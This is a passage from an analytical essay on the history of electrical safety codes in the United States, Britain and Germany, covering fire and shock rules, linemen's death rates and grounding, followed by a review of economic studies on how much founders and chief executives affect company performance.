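Some sociologists give much more weight to personal connections. Mark Granovetter and Patrick McGuire, in *The Making of an Industry* (1998), argue that the electricity industry was shaped largely by the circle around Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, who took charge of Chicago's Edison company in 1892. In the 1890s, city-owned power stations and small generators in individual buildings were both serious alternatives to large private stations. They say Insull and his associates used old friendships and two trade bodies, NELA and the Association of Edison Illuminating Companies, to make large private stations the norm. Chi-nien Chung (1997) made a related argument about how the two associations were run.

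The network argument may well explain who came to own the power stations, but it explains little about what the wiring rules required. Edison's circle was prominent at the conference. Hammer chaired it, the delegates deferred to Kennelly's measurements of how wires heat up, and Edward Johnson, who had signed the Edison company's warning against alternating current in 1888, attended. But these men no longer shared an employer or an interest. Johnson was now president of the Interior Conduit and Insulation Company, which stood to gain if inspectors insisted on insulated tubes. Kennelly said it was odd to forbid bare pipe in houses when it held a hundred miles of wire under New York's streets, and the code's description of conduits as raceways was closer to his view. Insull did not attend, and he became NELA's president only after the delegates had recommended the code.

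Edison influenced the code more through equipment he had designed years earlier. The rules were much less strict for circuits of 300 volts or less, which builders could hide in walls, while higher-voltage wires normally had to stay visible. Crocker thought the limit dated from Edison's three-wire system of 1883, which then ran at up to 250 volts. The code also included a note clarifying that its spacing rule did not forbid the three-wire arrangement.

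A committee could hardly call a design unsafe once thousands of buildings used it. The delegates had this difficulty with bus bars, the heavy metal strips that carry current behind a power station's switchboard. Brophy wanted the high-voltage ones covered because they could kill an attendant. Merrill replied that 80 per cent of the country's plants had bare ones and would be hard to change. The 1897 code allowed bare metal.

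## Why did protection from shock come later than protection from fire?

The National Electrical Code of 1897 was mainly a fire code, though it also kept some dangerous equipment away from people. No one began writing national rules mainly to prevent shocks until 1913, when the federal Bureau of Standards started that work. In *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918), the Bureau wrote that city inspectors had paid far more attention to fires than to accidents, partly because "no adequate set of rules" for accidents had existed.

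While preparing its *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915), the Bureau found that relatively few companies had printed operating rules, and that most of those rule books were far from complete. An owner who cared about his linemen could have printed a page on how to check that a wire was dead, whatever his rivals did, because it would have cost almost nothing and lost no customers. Some managers may have assumed that linemen learned such things by watching each other, but the shortage of rule books suggests that few leaders were protecting workers where the law did not require it.

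### Who paid for a death

Fire insurers had a financial interest in safer wiring, but nobody with similar influence lost money when a lineman was killed. Employers could usually defeat a lawsuit, so most of the cost fell on widows and children, who could not make a power station change its equipment.

The public was not much better protected. The Bureau's circular describes a hundred electrical accidents in 1913, drawn mostly from newspaper reports. In one, a power company refused a fire chief's request to turn off the current in wires near a burning building. The fire burned through some of the wires, which fell on a wire clothesline and electrocuted a man in his back yard.

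Shocks were also harder than fires to prevent by inspection. A wire stays the same thickness after an inspector measures it, but a lineman's life often depended on what other people did that day. Of the 293 rules in the Bureau's draft code, 116 were about how to operate equipment rather than build it. An inspection a week earlier could not have prevented the accident in another of the 1913 cases. A lineman climbed a pole to splice a wire after someone assured him that the current was off. The station had cut it off, but another wire had crossed his and brought it to 2,500 volts. He fell unconscious, and doctors worked on him for more than three hours before he showed any sign of life.

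Insurers recorded fires, but hardly anyone had to keep a proper count of deaths at work. Chaney (1923), in *Statistics of Industrial Accidents in the United States*, quotes the statistician Frederick Hoffman, who found in 1914 that complete and trustworthy figures did not exist "for even a single important industry". The best figures were for railways, mining, and iron and steel.

### Did half of all linemen die?

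Electrical workers had organised long before the Bureau took an interest in them. Henry Miller, a lineman, spent a year travelling from city to city, finding work and setting up local unions. In November 1891, ten delegates met in the St. Louis boarding house where he lived and founded the national union that became the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), according to the union's *Remembering Henry Miller*.

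IBEW's *Henry Miller, Remembered by Those Who Knew Him* quotes Miller's roommate in Washington, who recalled that Miller had gone out nearly every stormy night of the previous winter to a circuit that ran through trees and "had defective insulation". In July 1896 Miller touched a live wire at the top of a pole. The shock, which IBEW puts at 2,200 volts, threw him to the ground, and he died the next day.

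Accounts differ on what share of linemen died on the job in those years. People often say half, but IBEW Local 90's *Our History* limits that figure to "certain cities", and Dean (2021), in *When It Comes to Safety, We Owe It to Each Other*, limits it to some parts of the country. Electricity Today's *How Dangerous Is Linemen Work* gives nearly one in four. *The Evolution of Linemen Safety*, from the equipment supplier Border States, gives one in three but says the records are "not confirmable". None of the four cites a source or says whether the deaths happened over a year, a decade or a career.

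Local 90 also states that electrical workers died or were injured at twice the rate of other industrial workers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that half of linemen died. If their trade was only twice as deadly as others, about a quarter of all industrial workers would have died at work.

About 3.4 per cent of a group of linemen would have to die each year for half of them to die over twenty-year careers. Chaney's bulletin has the best figures for comparison, though they come from a generation after the union's founding. One light and power company had 19 deaths in about 3,500 worker-years between 1918 and 1922, or 0.54 per cent a year. A larger group had 5 deaths among 5,600 workers in 1921, or 0.09 per cent.

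Those rates cover all employees, and the rates for linemen were presumably higher. The table below is based on the extreme assumption that linemen were a third of the workforce and accounted for every death.

| | Deaths per year, all staff | Deaths per year, linemen (assumed) | Linemen dead after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company, 1918–22 | 0.54% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Larger group, 1921 | 0.09% | 0.27% | 5% |
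| Rate needed for the "half" claim | – | 3.4% | 50% |

One in four men who spent twenty years at a bad company could therefore conceivably have died in the trade. For half to have died, the death rate would need to have been twice as high. That could have happened in some city in the 1890s, when men like Miller worked on badly insulated wires in storms, but there is no good evidence that it did. Many linemen also left the trade after a few years, which would lower the share who died in it.

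The work was certainly far more dangerous than it is now. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, power-line workers died at a rate of 19 to 24 per 100,000 a year from 2011 to 2015, or about 0.02 per cent. That is less than a quarter of the 1921 rate for the larger group, which included people who never climbed a pole.

### Making deaths expensive

States began passing workers' compensation laws around 1911. Covered employers had to pay benefits on a fixed scale for an injury or death at work, whoever was at fault, and workers generally gave up the right to sue. Suppose that before such a law one bereaved family in five won $5,000, so that a death cost the employer $1,000 on average. If the law gives every family $3,000, the average cost triples, even though each family gets less than a successful lawsuit would have brought. At these invented amounts, the annual bill for the single company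 in Chaney's figures, which lost about four workers a year, would rise from about $4,000 to about $11,000.

The laws spread unevenly. Georgia's took effect only in 1921, Arkansas still had none when Chaney compiled his figures, and in several states employers could choose whether to take part.

Employers could insure themselves against these payments, so casualty insurers (those that cover injuries) had a financial reason to protect linemen, just as fire insurers had to protect buildings. They charged more where safeguards were missing and gave credit for extra ones. According to the Bureau of Standards, they tried to match each charge to the size of the hazard, so that an employer saved most by fixing the worst defect first. Official inspectors sometimes concentrated on minor faults instead. The insurers' rating body, the Workmen's Compensation Service Bureau, criticised early drafts of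 the new safety code and then used the code as a standard for pricing the insurance of power stations and lines.

The Bureau of Standards announced its plan for the code at the lighting companies' 1913 convention in Chicago. The United Gas Improvement Company of Philadelphia gave an illustrated talk there, later published as *Accident Prevention* (1913). Pennsylvania did not pass a compensation law until 1915, so the company took an interest in safety before its home state made accidents more expensive. But other states already had such laws, and its managers could expect Pennsylvania to pass one too.

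The Bureau had offered to help add rules on shock to the existing fire code, but at a conference in November 1914 the fire code's committee and others preferred to keep the two separate. The Bureau's engineers then took their drafts around the country for more than two years, and one meeting lasted nearly two weeks. The IBEW, which had no delegate when the fire code was written, was among the organisations that helped. The first drafts stated general aims and left the methods open, but the companies' own engineers repeatedly asked for more detail, to leave less to inspectors' judgement.

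The Bureau issued the National Electrical Safety Code for trial in November 1916, and people had bought about 12,000 copies by the following October. The Bureau could not enforce the code. Enforcement was up to the states, through industrial commissions, which dealt mainly with workplaces, and utilities commissions, which supervised companies such as electricity suppliers. Most commissions only recommended the code or consulted it. Pennsylvania's labour department made nearly all of it binding from July 1917, but left out the part on building power lines.

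It is hard to tell how many lives any of this saved. At the company in Chaney's bulletin, injuries per million hours worked rose from 36 in 1918 to 59 in 1920, then fell to 13 in 1922. Annual deaths over the five years were three, two, seven, five and two, which is too erratic to show a trend. Lewis DeBlois, who directed safety engineering for an association of casualty insurers, concluded in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?* that the available national statistics could not answer that question.

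### Connecting the house to the earth

In the first accident on the Bureau's list, a young woman reached for the electric light in her bathroom. The wires supplying the house had touched a 2,300-volt line. The shock threw her to the floor and burned her so badly that surgeons had to amputate her hands.

Grounding the low-voltage circuit could have prevented this. A transformer supplies a house with perhaps 110 volts between its two wires. If neither wire is connected to the earth, nothing fixes the voltage between the house wiring and the ground. When a 2,300-volt line touches that wiring, the voltage across the lamps may stay at 110, but the whole circuit can rise to about 2,300 volts relative to the ground. If a person standing with wet feet then touches a live socket, and their body has a resistance of 1,000 ohms, they could receive 2.3 amperes, many times a fatal current.

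With one of the house wires connected to the earth, current from the high-voltage line has an easier path than through a person. The voltage left on the wiring equals that current multiplied by the resistance of the ground connection:

V = I × R

Suppose 20 amperes flow before a fuse on the high-voltage line melts. A connection to a metal water main might have a resistance of half an ohm, so the voltage of the house wiring would rise by only 10 volts. With an iron pipe driven into dry soil, which might have a resistance of 25 ohms, it would rise by 500 volts, which could still kill. The Bureau considered 25 ohms the highest acceptable resistance for such a connection. It required at least two of them for a low-voltage circuit without a water main, but warned that even two might not bring the resistance down to 25 ohms.

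Grounding could look like a step backwards to a fire insurer. When neither wire of a circuit is connected to the earth, a damaged spot touching a metal pipe normally does little harm, because the current has no way back. A short circuit requires a second fault on the other wire. When one wire is deliberately grounded, the first fault on the other wire can cause a large current and perhaps a fire. Grounding also makes ordinary shocks more likely, since anyone who touches the live wire while standing on a wet floor completes the circuit.

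So grounding seemed to increase the risk of fire and small shocks in order to prevent rarer shocks from the high-voltage line. But those rarer shocks made up much of the danger. Crossed wires were the known or suspected cause of six of the Bureau's fourteen indoor accidents to the public. High voltage in house wiring or telephone wires could also start fires, and a large current through a good ground connection at least melts the fuse quickly. In the online discussion *Grounding 1908*, a contributor named Ed quotes an old handbook as saying that effective grounding greatly reduced "both the hazard to life and the fire hazard" when wires crossed.

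The evidence that New York's fire underwriters condemned grounding in 1892 is thin, though this common claim fits the insurers' interests. The claim that the National Electrical Code required grounding from 1913 is more plausible, but the dispute continued after that. *Ground Connections for Electrical Systems* (Peters, 1918), a study for the Bureau of Standards, found "fair agreement" about what to ground but continuing argument about how far to go, and reported that accidents from inadequate connections were not infrequent. In December 1917, Indiana's utilities commission ordered companies to follow the safety code's rules for grounding low-voltage circuits, which suggests that some were not already doing so.

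Linemen needed to apply the same idea differently. Before working on a dead wire, a crew can temporarily connect it to the earth, so that if another wire touches it or someone turns the power back on, most of the current bypasses the workers. According to *The Evolution of Personal Protective Grounding Part 1*, companies at first left this to the foreman, and it became common practice only by the 1940s. It might have prevented the fall of the lineman whose dead wire became live at 2,500 volts.

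### The long-run record

Early national totals for deaths from electric current are unreliable. The Census Bureau compiled annual death statistics only for states that registered deaths well enough, and did not cover every state until 1933. Its count could therefore rise because electricity was killing more people or only because another state had joined.

The Bureau of Standards' examples from 1913 include about 90 deaths, and the Bureau stressed that they were not a full count. The United States generated roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the time, which would have killed about three people at the 2001 death rate per kilowatt-hour. Each unit of electricity was therefore at least thirty times as deadly in 1913 as in 2001. The comparison per person is much less clear, because 90 deaths among some 97 million Americans comes to 0.9 per million, which is below the 2001 rate. The true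 rate in 1913 was higher, but these cases are too incomplete to establish by how much.

Modern figures are much better. *2001 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Chowdhury, 2004) used death certificates to count 630 electrocutions in the United States in 1991 and 411 in 2001. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) counted 281 in 2020. The rates below use approximate figures for population and electricity sales.

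| Year | Electrocutions | Per million people | Per 100 billion kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 630 | 2.5 | 23 |
| 2001 | 411 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 2020 | 281 | 0.85 | 8 |

The rate for consumer products, such as appliances and power tools, fell from 0.99 per million people in 1991 to 0.63 in 2001. It averaged 0.31 from 2018 to 2020, but the later estimates exclude some kinds of accidents that the earlier ones counted, such as direct contact with power lines, so part of that drop comes from the narrower definition. In the later series, the rate rose between 2011 and 2020.

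Much of that rise came from a hobby called fractal wood burning, in which people use high voltage, often from microwave oven parts, to burn branching patterns into wood. It accounted for about a third of the product deaths reported from 2018 to 2020. Without the deaths from this hobby, the average rate would have been about 0.21, close to that of the preceding years.

Several devices probably contributed to the longer decline. Outlets with a third, grounded connection let a faulty appliance blow a fuse instead of leaving its metal case live. Double-insulated tools have no exposed metal that a single fault can make live. The ground-fault circuit interrupter compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If about 5 milliamperes are missing, they may be passing through somebody's body, and the interrupter cuts the power in a fraction of a second, which neither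 a fuse nor a grounded circuit does. One of the men on the Bureau's list died in a wet garage when he touched a worn lamp cord that carried, by the electric company's account, no more than 110 volts.

Charles Dalziel, a University of California professor rather than an electric company founder, invented the ground-fault circuit interrupter after years of measuring how much current people could withstand. From the 1970s, the National Electrical Code required interrupters in bathrooms and outdoors, and later in garages and kitchens. Federal workplace rules also became stricter, and a 1994 standard covered work on power lines.

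We cannot tell from national death counts how much each of these helped. The code mainly affects new wiring, so a new rule takes decades to spread through the country's houses, and other things change in the meantime. For example, Chowdhury estimated that antennas were involved in 8 deaths in 2001, typically because someone raised a metal mast into a power line. Hanway and colleagues found only 8 reported antenna deaths in the ten years from 2011 to 2020. Cable and satellite television may have done as much to prevent those deaths as any safety rule. Electrical fires are even harder to track over a century, because investigators often cannot tell whether a damaged wire started a fire or was damaged by it.

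Electrical deaths at work have stopped falling. ESFI (2026), an American electrical-safety charity, reports that they stayed roughly level from 2011 to 2024. Contact with overhead power lines caused 49 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of the victims did not work in electrical trades.

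## Did Britain and Germany, with other founders, take a different path?

Britain and Germany electrified with much the same lamps, dynamos and cables as the United States, but different people ran their leading companies. If founders' character strongly shaped electrical safety, the three countries should have dealt with the same hazards in noticeably different ways.

In Britain, the engineers R. E. B. Crompton and Sebastian Ferranti stood out. Crompton built dynamos at Chelmsford and preferred low-voltage direct current. Ferranti worked with alternating current at very high voltages and disputed Edison's 1889 article on the dangers of electricity. In Germany, the leading industrialists were Werner von Siemens, whose firm Siemens & Halske made electrical equipment, and Emil Rathenau, who founded the German Edison Company and turned it into AEG. Both countries' industries had ties to the Americans.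 Rathenau began with Edison's patents, Edison had a company in London, and Britain's best-funded electrical firm, Anglo-American Brush, sold Charles Brush's arc lights.

### The British rules of 1882

In February 1882, Musgrave Heaphy, an engineer at the London insurer Phoenix Fire Office, published a report on electrical fires with a set of wiring rules. New York's insurers had issued theirs four months earlier, although Heaphy's obituary, in Grace's Guide's *Musgrave Heaphy*, calls his the first wiring code. The German insurance engineer Blumhagen describes the main requirements in *90 Jahre Sicherheitsvorschriften für elektrische Einrichtungen in Deutschland* (1973). Each building needed a main switch and correctly sized and placed fuses, and wires that passed through wood needed a fireproof barrier. The insurer's expert had to approve the materials before work began, and the owner had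 to keep a book of regular insulation measurements.

That May, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee that included Crompton and Alexander Siemens, from the London branch of the Siemens family firm. The committee produced 21 rules in six weeks. In these *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*, it called fuses "of the very essence of safety" and allowed no wire to get hotter than 150°F.

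Despite the title, the last two rules dealt with shock. They limited anyone's exposure indoors to 60 volts of alternating current, and the difference between any two points in a room to 200 volts of any kind. Edison's 110-volt lamps and Westinghouse's 50-volt house wiring would both have met these limits. The British engineers set the stricter limit for alternating current six years before Harold Brown began his campaign against it, so the belief that alternating current was more dangerous did not originate in Edison's quarrel with Westinghouse.

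*The Electric Light and the Insurance Companies*, a newspaper article of October 1882, said that the engineers had drawn up their rules to guide insurers. Most insurers ignored the rules. According to the IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, Britain had at least 26 sets of rules by 1899, two years after the Americans agreed on one. A contractor wiring a house had to satisfy both the electricity supplier and the householder's insurer. It took until 1916 for more than 50 insurers to adopt the engineers' rules.

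### A law that companies avoided

The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, authorise electricity supply in two ways. A licence lasted up to seven years and needed the consent of every local authority in the area. A provisional order could last longer and did not need that consent, but Parliament had to confirm it. The Board could attach safety conditions to either, and it did so town by town. In about 1892, for example, it wrote *Regulations and conditions for securing the safety of the public* for Hull.

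The Act mattered most to companies that needed to dig up streets. Others got round it by hanging their wires over roofs, which required only the householders' permission (Kennedy and Delargy, *The False Start*, 2025). A Liverpool company started this way in 1883 and did not ask for official approval until 1888.

The largest of these systems, Ferranti's at the Grosvenor Gallery in London, supplied 20,000 lamps by 1888 through 70 miles of overhead cable at 2,400 volts. Hedges, in *Central-Station Electric Lighting* (1888), complained that the "too-confiding householder" had no idea that the cable on his roof weighed 1¾ tons to the mile. The Board had by then granted 64 orders and licences to companies and 17 to local authorities, but its president knew of none that anyone had used. The safety conditions attached to them therefore protected almost nobody. Like New York's first law on overhead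 wires, the Act left high-voltage cables overhead for years.

Parliament amended the Act in August 1888, and the Board then made rules for overhead wires. The wires had to hang at least 20 feet above a street, or 30 feet where they crossed it, on supports no more than 200 feet apart. The Board classed a wire as high-pressure above 300 volts of direct current or 150 of alternating current, so it too treated alternating current as more dangerous.

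Ferranti's system raised the problem of grounding, which later divided Americans. Its transformers could at first give customers a dangerous shock, so the company connected one side of every house circuit to the earth. Hedges disapproved because grounding put more strain on the high-voltage insulation, and he preferred a device that would cut off a leaking transformer. The company was well ahead of American practice on grounding, but it also supplied houses at 100 volts of alternating current, far above the 60 that the engineers had recommended. Because the company was more cautious than others in some ways and less in others, it is hard to infer Ferranti's character from its record.

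### Germany without a law

German insurers issued their first rules on 20 August 1883. Blumhagen writes that over the following years, representatives of the electrical industry, fearing that rigid rules would hamper a young technology, repeatedly persuaded the authorities not to legislate. Edison had publicly asked for legal limits, though his own system already met them.

The insurers became more active around 1891. They heard that some American insurers were refusing to cover buildings with electric light, and electrical equipment caused 21 fires at an exhibition in Frankfurt. They asked O. May, a manufacturer who had just translated the sixteenth edition of the Phoenix rules, to help update their own. Siemens & Halske, AEG and two other manufacturers joined the committee, and the new rules came out in February 1893.

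The Verband Deutscher Elektrotechniker (VDE), the association of German electrical engineers, then began to write its own rules. An early draft required an expert to inspect every new installation and return once a year, as the insurers' rules did. An engineer named von Gaisberg objected that this would harass owners. The final version specified how to measure insulation but not how often, which is one reason the insurers kept their own rules.

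The VDE's committee adopted the code at Eisenach on 23 November 1895. The VDE Verlag's *Vorwort zur 5. Auflage* quotes the committee's chairman, Emil Budde, as saying that every member had given up points he believed in so that the vote could be unanimous. He expected two or three years of use to reveal the code's mistakes. The first rules for high voltage followed in 1898, according to a VDE table of editions.

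Werner von Siemens died in 1892, before the VDE started work. His firm and Rathenau's had helped the insurers anyway. Both firms had the same commercial reason to help as Edison had in New York.

### The dates side by side

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public supply | 1879, San Francisco (arc lamps) | 1881, Godalming | About 1885, Berlin |
| First insurers' rules | October 1881 | February 1882 | August 1883 |
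| First engineers' code | 1897, jointly with insurers | June 1882 | November 1895 |
| First binding state rule | 1884, New York State (not enforced until 1889) | 1882 Act (hardly used before 1888) | 1937, national ordinance |

Fire insurers wrote the first rules in all three countries, within 22 months of one another. The later dates vary much more. Britain already had a society of telegraph engineers who understood insulation and fuses, which probably explains why its engineers had a code so early. The German date is for the first national duty to follow the profession's recognised rules, but individual cities or states may have acted sooner.

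None of this shows which country was safest, because there seem to be no comparable figures for deaths or fires from electricity in the three countries in these years. Blumhagen's only early counts are the 21 fires at Frankfurt and four at an exhibition in Paris, which aren't enough to work out a national rate.

### Why did Britain have so few lamps?

Shiman, in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993), counts 235,000 arc lights in the United States in 1890 and only 700 on British streets. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the American figure includes lamps in factories and shops. But the United States also had more than forty times as many central stations per person, with almost 2,000 in 1891 compared with about 25 in Britain in 1889.

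People in the industry blamed the 1882 Act, which allowed a local authority to buy a company's system after 21 years for the second-hand value of the equipment. Suppose a station cost £10,000 and its equipment would fetch £2,000. For a 5 per cent return, investors would need about £724 a year if they had to sell after 21 years, but about £559 if they could keep the station for 42 years, as the 1888 amendment allowed. Under the original law, the same station had to earn about 30 per cent more each year. One group of promoters spent £16,000 on a station at Victoria in London, then gave up rather than accept the purchase clause. British electrical companies raised £91,000 in 1886 and £745,000 in 1888, when the amendment passed.

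Kennedy and Delargy think the Act did harm, but less than people have claimed. Local authorities bought 17 companies before 1914, and only one sale was compulsory. The competent companies earned their investors an average of 11.1 per cent a year. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four of the 17 companies are known to date from before the amendment, and their returns ranged from 2.7 to 12.4 per cent. Investors in 1883 also could not have known that councils would pay so well.

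Kennedy and Delargy put more of the blame on the directors of Anglo-American Brush. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million into British electrical companies, about half of it into this firm and the local companies that had bought rights to its equipment. In August the directors distributed the cash from those local companies as a 100 per cent dividend to shareholders and a bonus for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The directors escaped the demand because they had issued themselves fully paid shares. The share price collapsed, and investors avoided the industry for years.

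The dividend is the best British evidence that leaders' character mattered, since more patient directors could have spent the money on better generators. It also made officials more suspicious. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for the Act, defended the large deposits that companies had to pay by saying they kept out speculators with "no knowledge, no ability, and no means". But the Act became law in the same month as the dividend, so their effects are hard to separate. The recovery of 1887 and 1888 suggests that the law mattered, though by then transformers had also made electricity cheaper to distribute.

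Cheap gas also held back electric lighting in Britain. In the early 1880s, 1,000 cubic feet cost $2.25 in New York and 79 cents in London. Shiman assumes that one arc lamp replaced five gas lamps, each burning 5 cubic feet an hour. An American city paying $1.50 for gas, the New York price by 1885, would spend 3.75 cents an hour on the gas lamps or 5 cents on the arc lamp, a third more. At the London price, the gas lamps would cost about 2 cents an hour, while Shiman estimates that a British company could have supplied an arc lamp for about 4.3 cents. Electric light would therefore have cost a British city more than twice as much as gas, and the London district of Chelsea did receive a bid of twice its gas bill.

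Price cannot be the whole explanation, because New York was willing to pay three times the cost of gas to light its central streets with electricity. Shiman concludes that British councils cared more about keeping costs down, and that the Act and the councils' hostility to private companies made matters worse.

Britain's slow start is therefore poor evidence that safety rules hold a technology back. American insurers asked for similar fuses and insulation while electric lighting boomed there. The parts of the 1882 Act that deterred investors were about local consent and compulsory purchase, which Parliament included because it feared another monopoly like gas. Kennedy and Delargy also criticise the restrictions a government committee put on Ferranti's high-voltage plans in 1889, but by then Britain was already far behind.

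### Were these separate tests?

Three groups of insurers dealt with very different founders, yet all wrote rules about fuses, insulation and wire thickness. The simplest explanation is that they faced the same kinds of fires and had the same reason to prevent them.

But they also copied one another. A London newspaper had summarised New York's rules by December 1881, and May translated the Phoenix rules into German. When Heaphy inspected Her Majesty's Theatre in London in 1885, he warned in the *Reports made by Musgrave Heaphy on the installation of arc lighting* that electric stage effects had set fire to the scenery at New York's Star Theatre the year before. Britain and Germany therefore don't independently confirm what happened in the United States. Copying also limited the founders' influence, because an insurer in Berlin could adopt a good rule from London whatever Siemens or Rathenau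 thought of it.

Britain offers something close to the natural experiment that the United States lacked. William Siemens, Werner's younger brother, ran the family's London firm and had just finished an electric railway in Ireland when he died unexpectedly in November 1883. Werner took control from Berlin and told the London firm to concentrate on undersea telegraph cables, and its promising work on lighting and railways stopped. William's death changed what a leading company built, but insurers and engineers had already written their rules and kept revising them after he died.

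The comparison could easily miss a smaller effect of character. If Crompton's linemen died half as often as Ferranti's because Crompton was more careful, the wiring rules would be the same, and no surviving national count would show the difference.

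## What do studies of founders and chief executives show about safety?

A single death, like William Siemens's, cannot show how much founders usually matter. Economists have data on more than a thousand founders' deaths and on the careers of thousands of chief executives (CEOs). Most of their research is about sales, profits and investment, not safety. It is still relevant, because leaders can affect a company's safety only if they affect what the company does.

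### When a founder dies

Becker and Hvide (2013), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, used records of about 65,000 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007. In 341 of them, a founder who had owned more than half the shares died before the end of 2009. They paired each of these companies with a similar one of the same age whose founder was still alive. After the death, sales fell by about 60 per cent and employment by about 17 per cent, relative to the paired company. Two years later, the companies that had lost their founder were about 20 percentage points less likely to be in business.

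The losses were about half as large when the founder had owned exactly half of the company, and about a quarter as large when the founder had owned less. Founders mattered about as much in companies that were nearly ten years old as in new ones. In a later study of nearly 1,500 deaths, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide (2022) again found that sales fell by about 60 per cent among the larger startups. The deaths of managers who had not founded the company did less damage, so the disruption of losing a boss probably does not explain the whole effect.

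The 2013 study had no information on causes of death, so a founder's long illness might have hurt the business before the death did. But the companies had not been doing noticeably worse beforehand than the companies they were paired with. The larger problem is that a founder's death shows how a company does without its founder, while the question about character is how it would do under a different one. A small building firm whose owner dies may lose the only person who knows its customers, whether that owner was kind or callous.

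Temporary absences have similar effects. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied companies while their CEO was in hospital, using data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms (INSEAD, 2020). The CEO's absence affected profitability and investment, most of all in growing and family-controlled companies. The absence of other senior executives had no similar effect.

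Large companies seem to depend much less on one person. In *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied 8,615 listed companies between 1990 and 2007. They looked for cases where the CEO had died, fallen ill or retired at a normal age, because a board that dismisses a CEO is often changing its strategy at the same time. After these departures, growth, investment, debt and profitability did not change significantly more than usual. That fits Mukunda's theory that filtered leaders are nearly interchangeable.

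### Managers who change companies

Another way to separate the effect of leaders from that of their companies is to follow the same person from one job to the next. If a manager borrowed heavily at one company and then at another, the habit probably came from the manager. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed slightly over 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. Only 117 moved from one CEO job to another. The rest were mostly finance chiefs, heads of divisions and other senior executives.

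Bertrand and Schoar first predicted each company's decisions from its own history and circumstances, then added the identity of the manager. On average, this raised the share of variation they could explain by more than four percentage points. Managers mattered most for decisions about acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cutting costs.

The authors offered two explanations. Managers may impose their own preferences when boards supervise them poorly, or boards may choose managers who already do what the company wants. A leader's character would be a separate cause only under the first explanation. Under the second, a board that has decided to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, but the safety budget would have shrunk under anyone it was willing to appoint.

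The finding is now in doubt. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate it and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned the managers at random to companies where they had never worked. These invented careers appeared to explain company decisions about as well as the real ones, so much of the managers' apparent effect may come from the statistical method.

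### How much of a CEO's record is luck?

Other researchers have tried to calculate what share of the differences in company profits is due to the CEO. Suppose companies as a whole earn 4 per cent a year on their assets, and one company earns 12 per cent in one year. Its industry averages 6 per cent, the company has averaged 9 over twenty years, and it has averaged 11 under its current CEO. The 8-point gap then divides into 2 points for the industry, 3 for the company, 2 for the CEO and 1 left unexplained. Researchers also allow for good and bad years in the economy. They square each part, so that positive and negative differences do not cancel out, and add up the squares for every company and year. The CEOs' share of the total is the "CEO effect".

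But a CEO who makes no difference will still, by luck, have average profits slightly above or below the company's. In 2014 Markus Fitza replaced real profits with random numbers and found a CEO effect of 13.3 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent in the real data. He concluded that only about 4 or 5 per cent was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated his test on 20,348 annual results from 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 companies. In random data, each extra average that researchers calculate absorbs about one 20,348th of the variation. Once each company has its own average, the CEOs add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 more, which should absorb about 11 per cent of the variation by chance alone, and this is the figure they found.

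They argued that a standard correction for this problem reduces the CEO effect to zero in random data but leaves 13 per cent in the real data. They also used multilevel modelling, which gives less weight to averages based on only a few years. The table shows how each method divides the variation in profits.

| Share of variation (%) | Standard method, real data | Standard method, random data | Multilevel model, real data | Multilevel model, random data |
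|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Industry | 9.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Company | 25.8 | 5.8 | 21.1 | 0.1 |
| CEO | 18.0 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 0.1 |
| Unexplained | 44.4 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 99.7 |

In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that chance should be modeled more realistically, since luck can last for years rather than changing at random each year. The CEO effect is then almost indistinguishable from luck, he argued, whichever method one uses. Quigley and Graffin accept that a CEO can inherit a successful product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, a recall of faulty ignition switches. They argue that such luck should cancel out over many CEOs, since it hides good or bad leadership as often as it creates a false appearance of it.

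That argument works for averages but not for variation. If half of all CEOs add one point to profits and half subtract one, the variance is 1. If luck then adds or subtracts another point at random for each CEO's whole tenure, a quarter of the CEOs end up at +2, half at 0 and a quarter at −2. Luck cancels the effect of half of them, yet the variance doubles to 2. Lasting luck therefore inflates the estimated CEO effect, and multilevel modelling cannot remove it.

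Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, studied 1,015 American companies and found that CEOs' effect on performance had grown. By the standard method, the share of variation in return on assets attributed to CEOs rose from 7.8 per cent in 1950–69 to 15.7 per cent in 1990–2009. But the unexplained share also doubled, from 22.9 to 46.7 per cent, and if the method attributes some random variation to CEOs, that alone would produce a rise. The multilevel estimate also rose, from 13.8 to 22.9 per cent, which is better evidence of a real change.

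CEOs of large companies probably affect profits, but nobody has established by how much. They could account for anywhere from very little to about a fifth of the variation in profits. Much of that effect must come from skill, and a CEO who is good at choosing products may be no more careful with other people's lives than other CEOs are.

### Do leaders affect safety?

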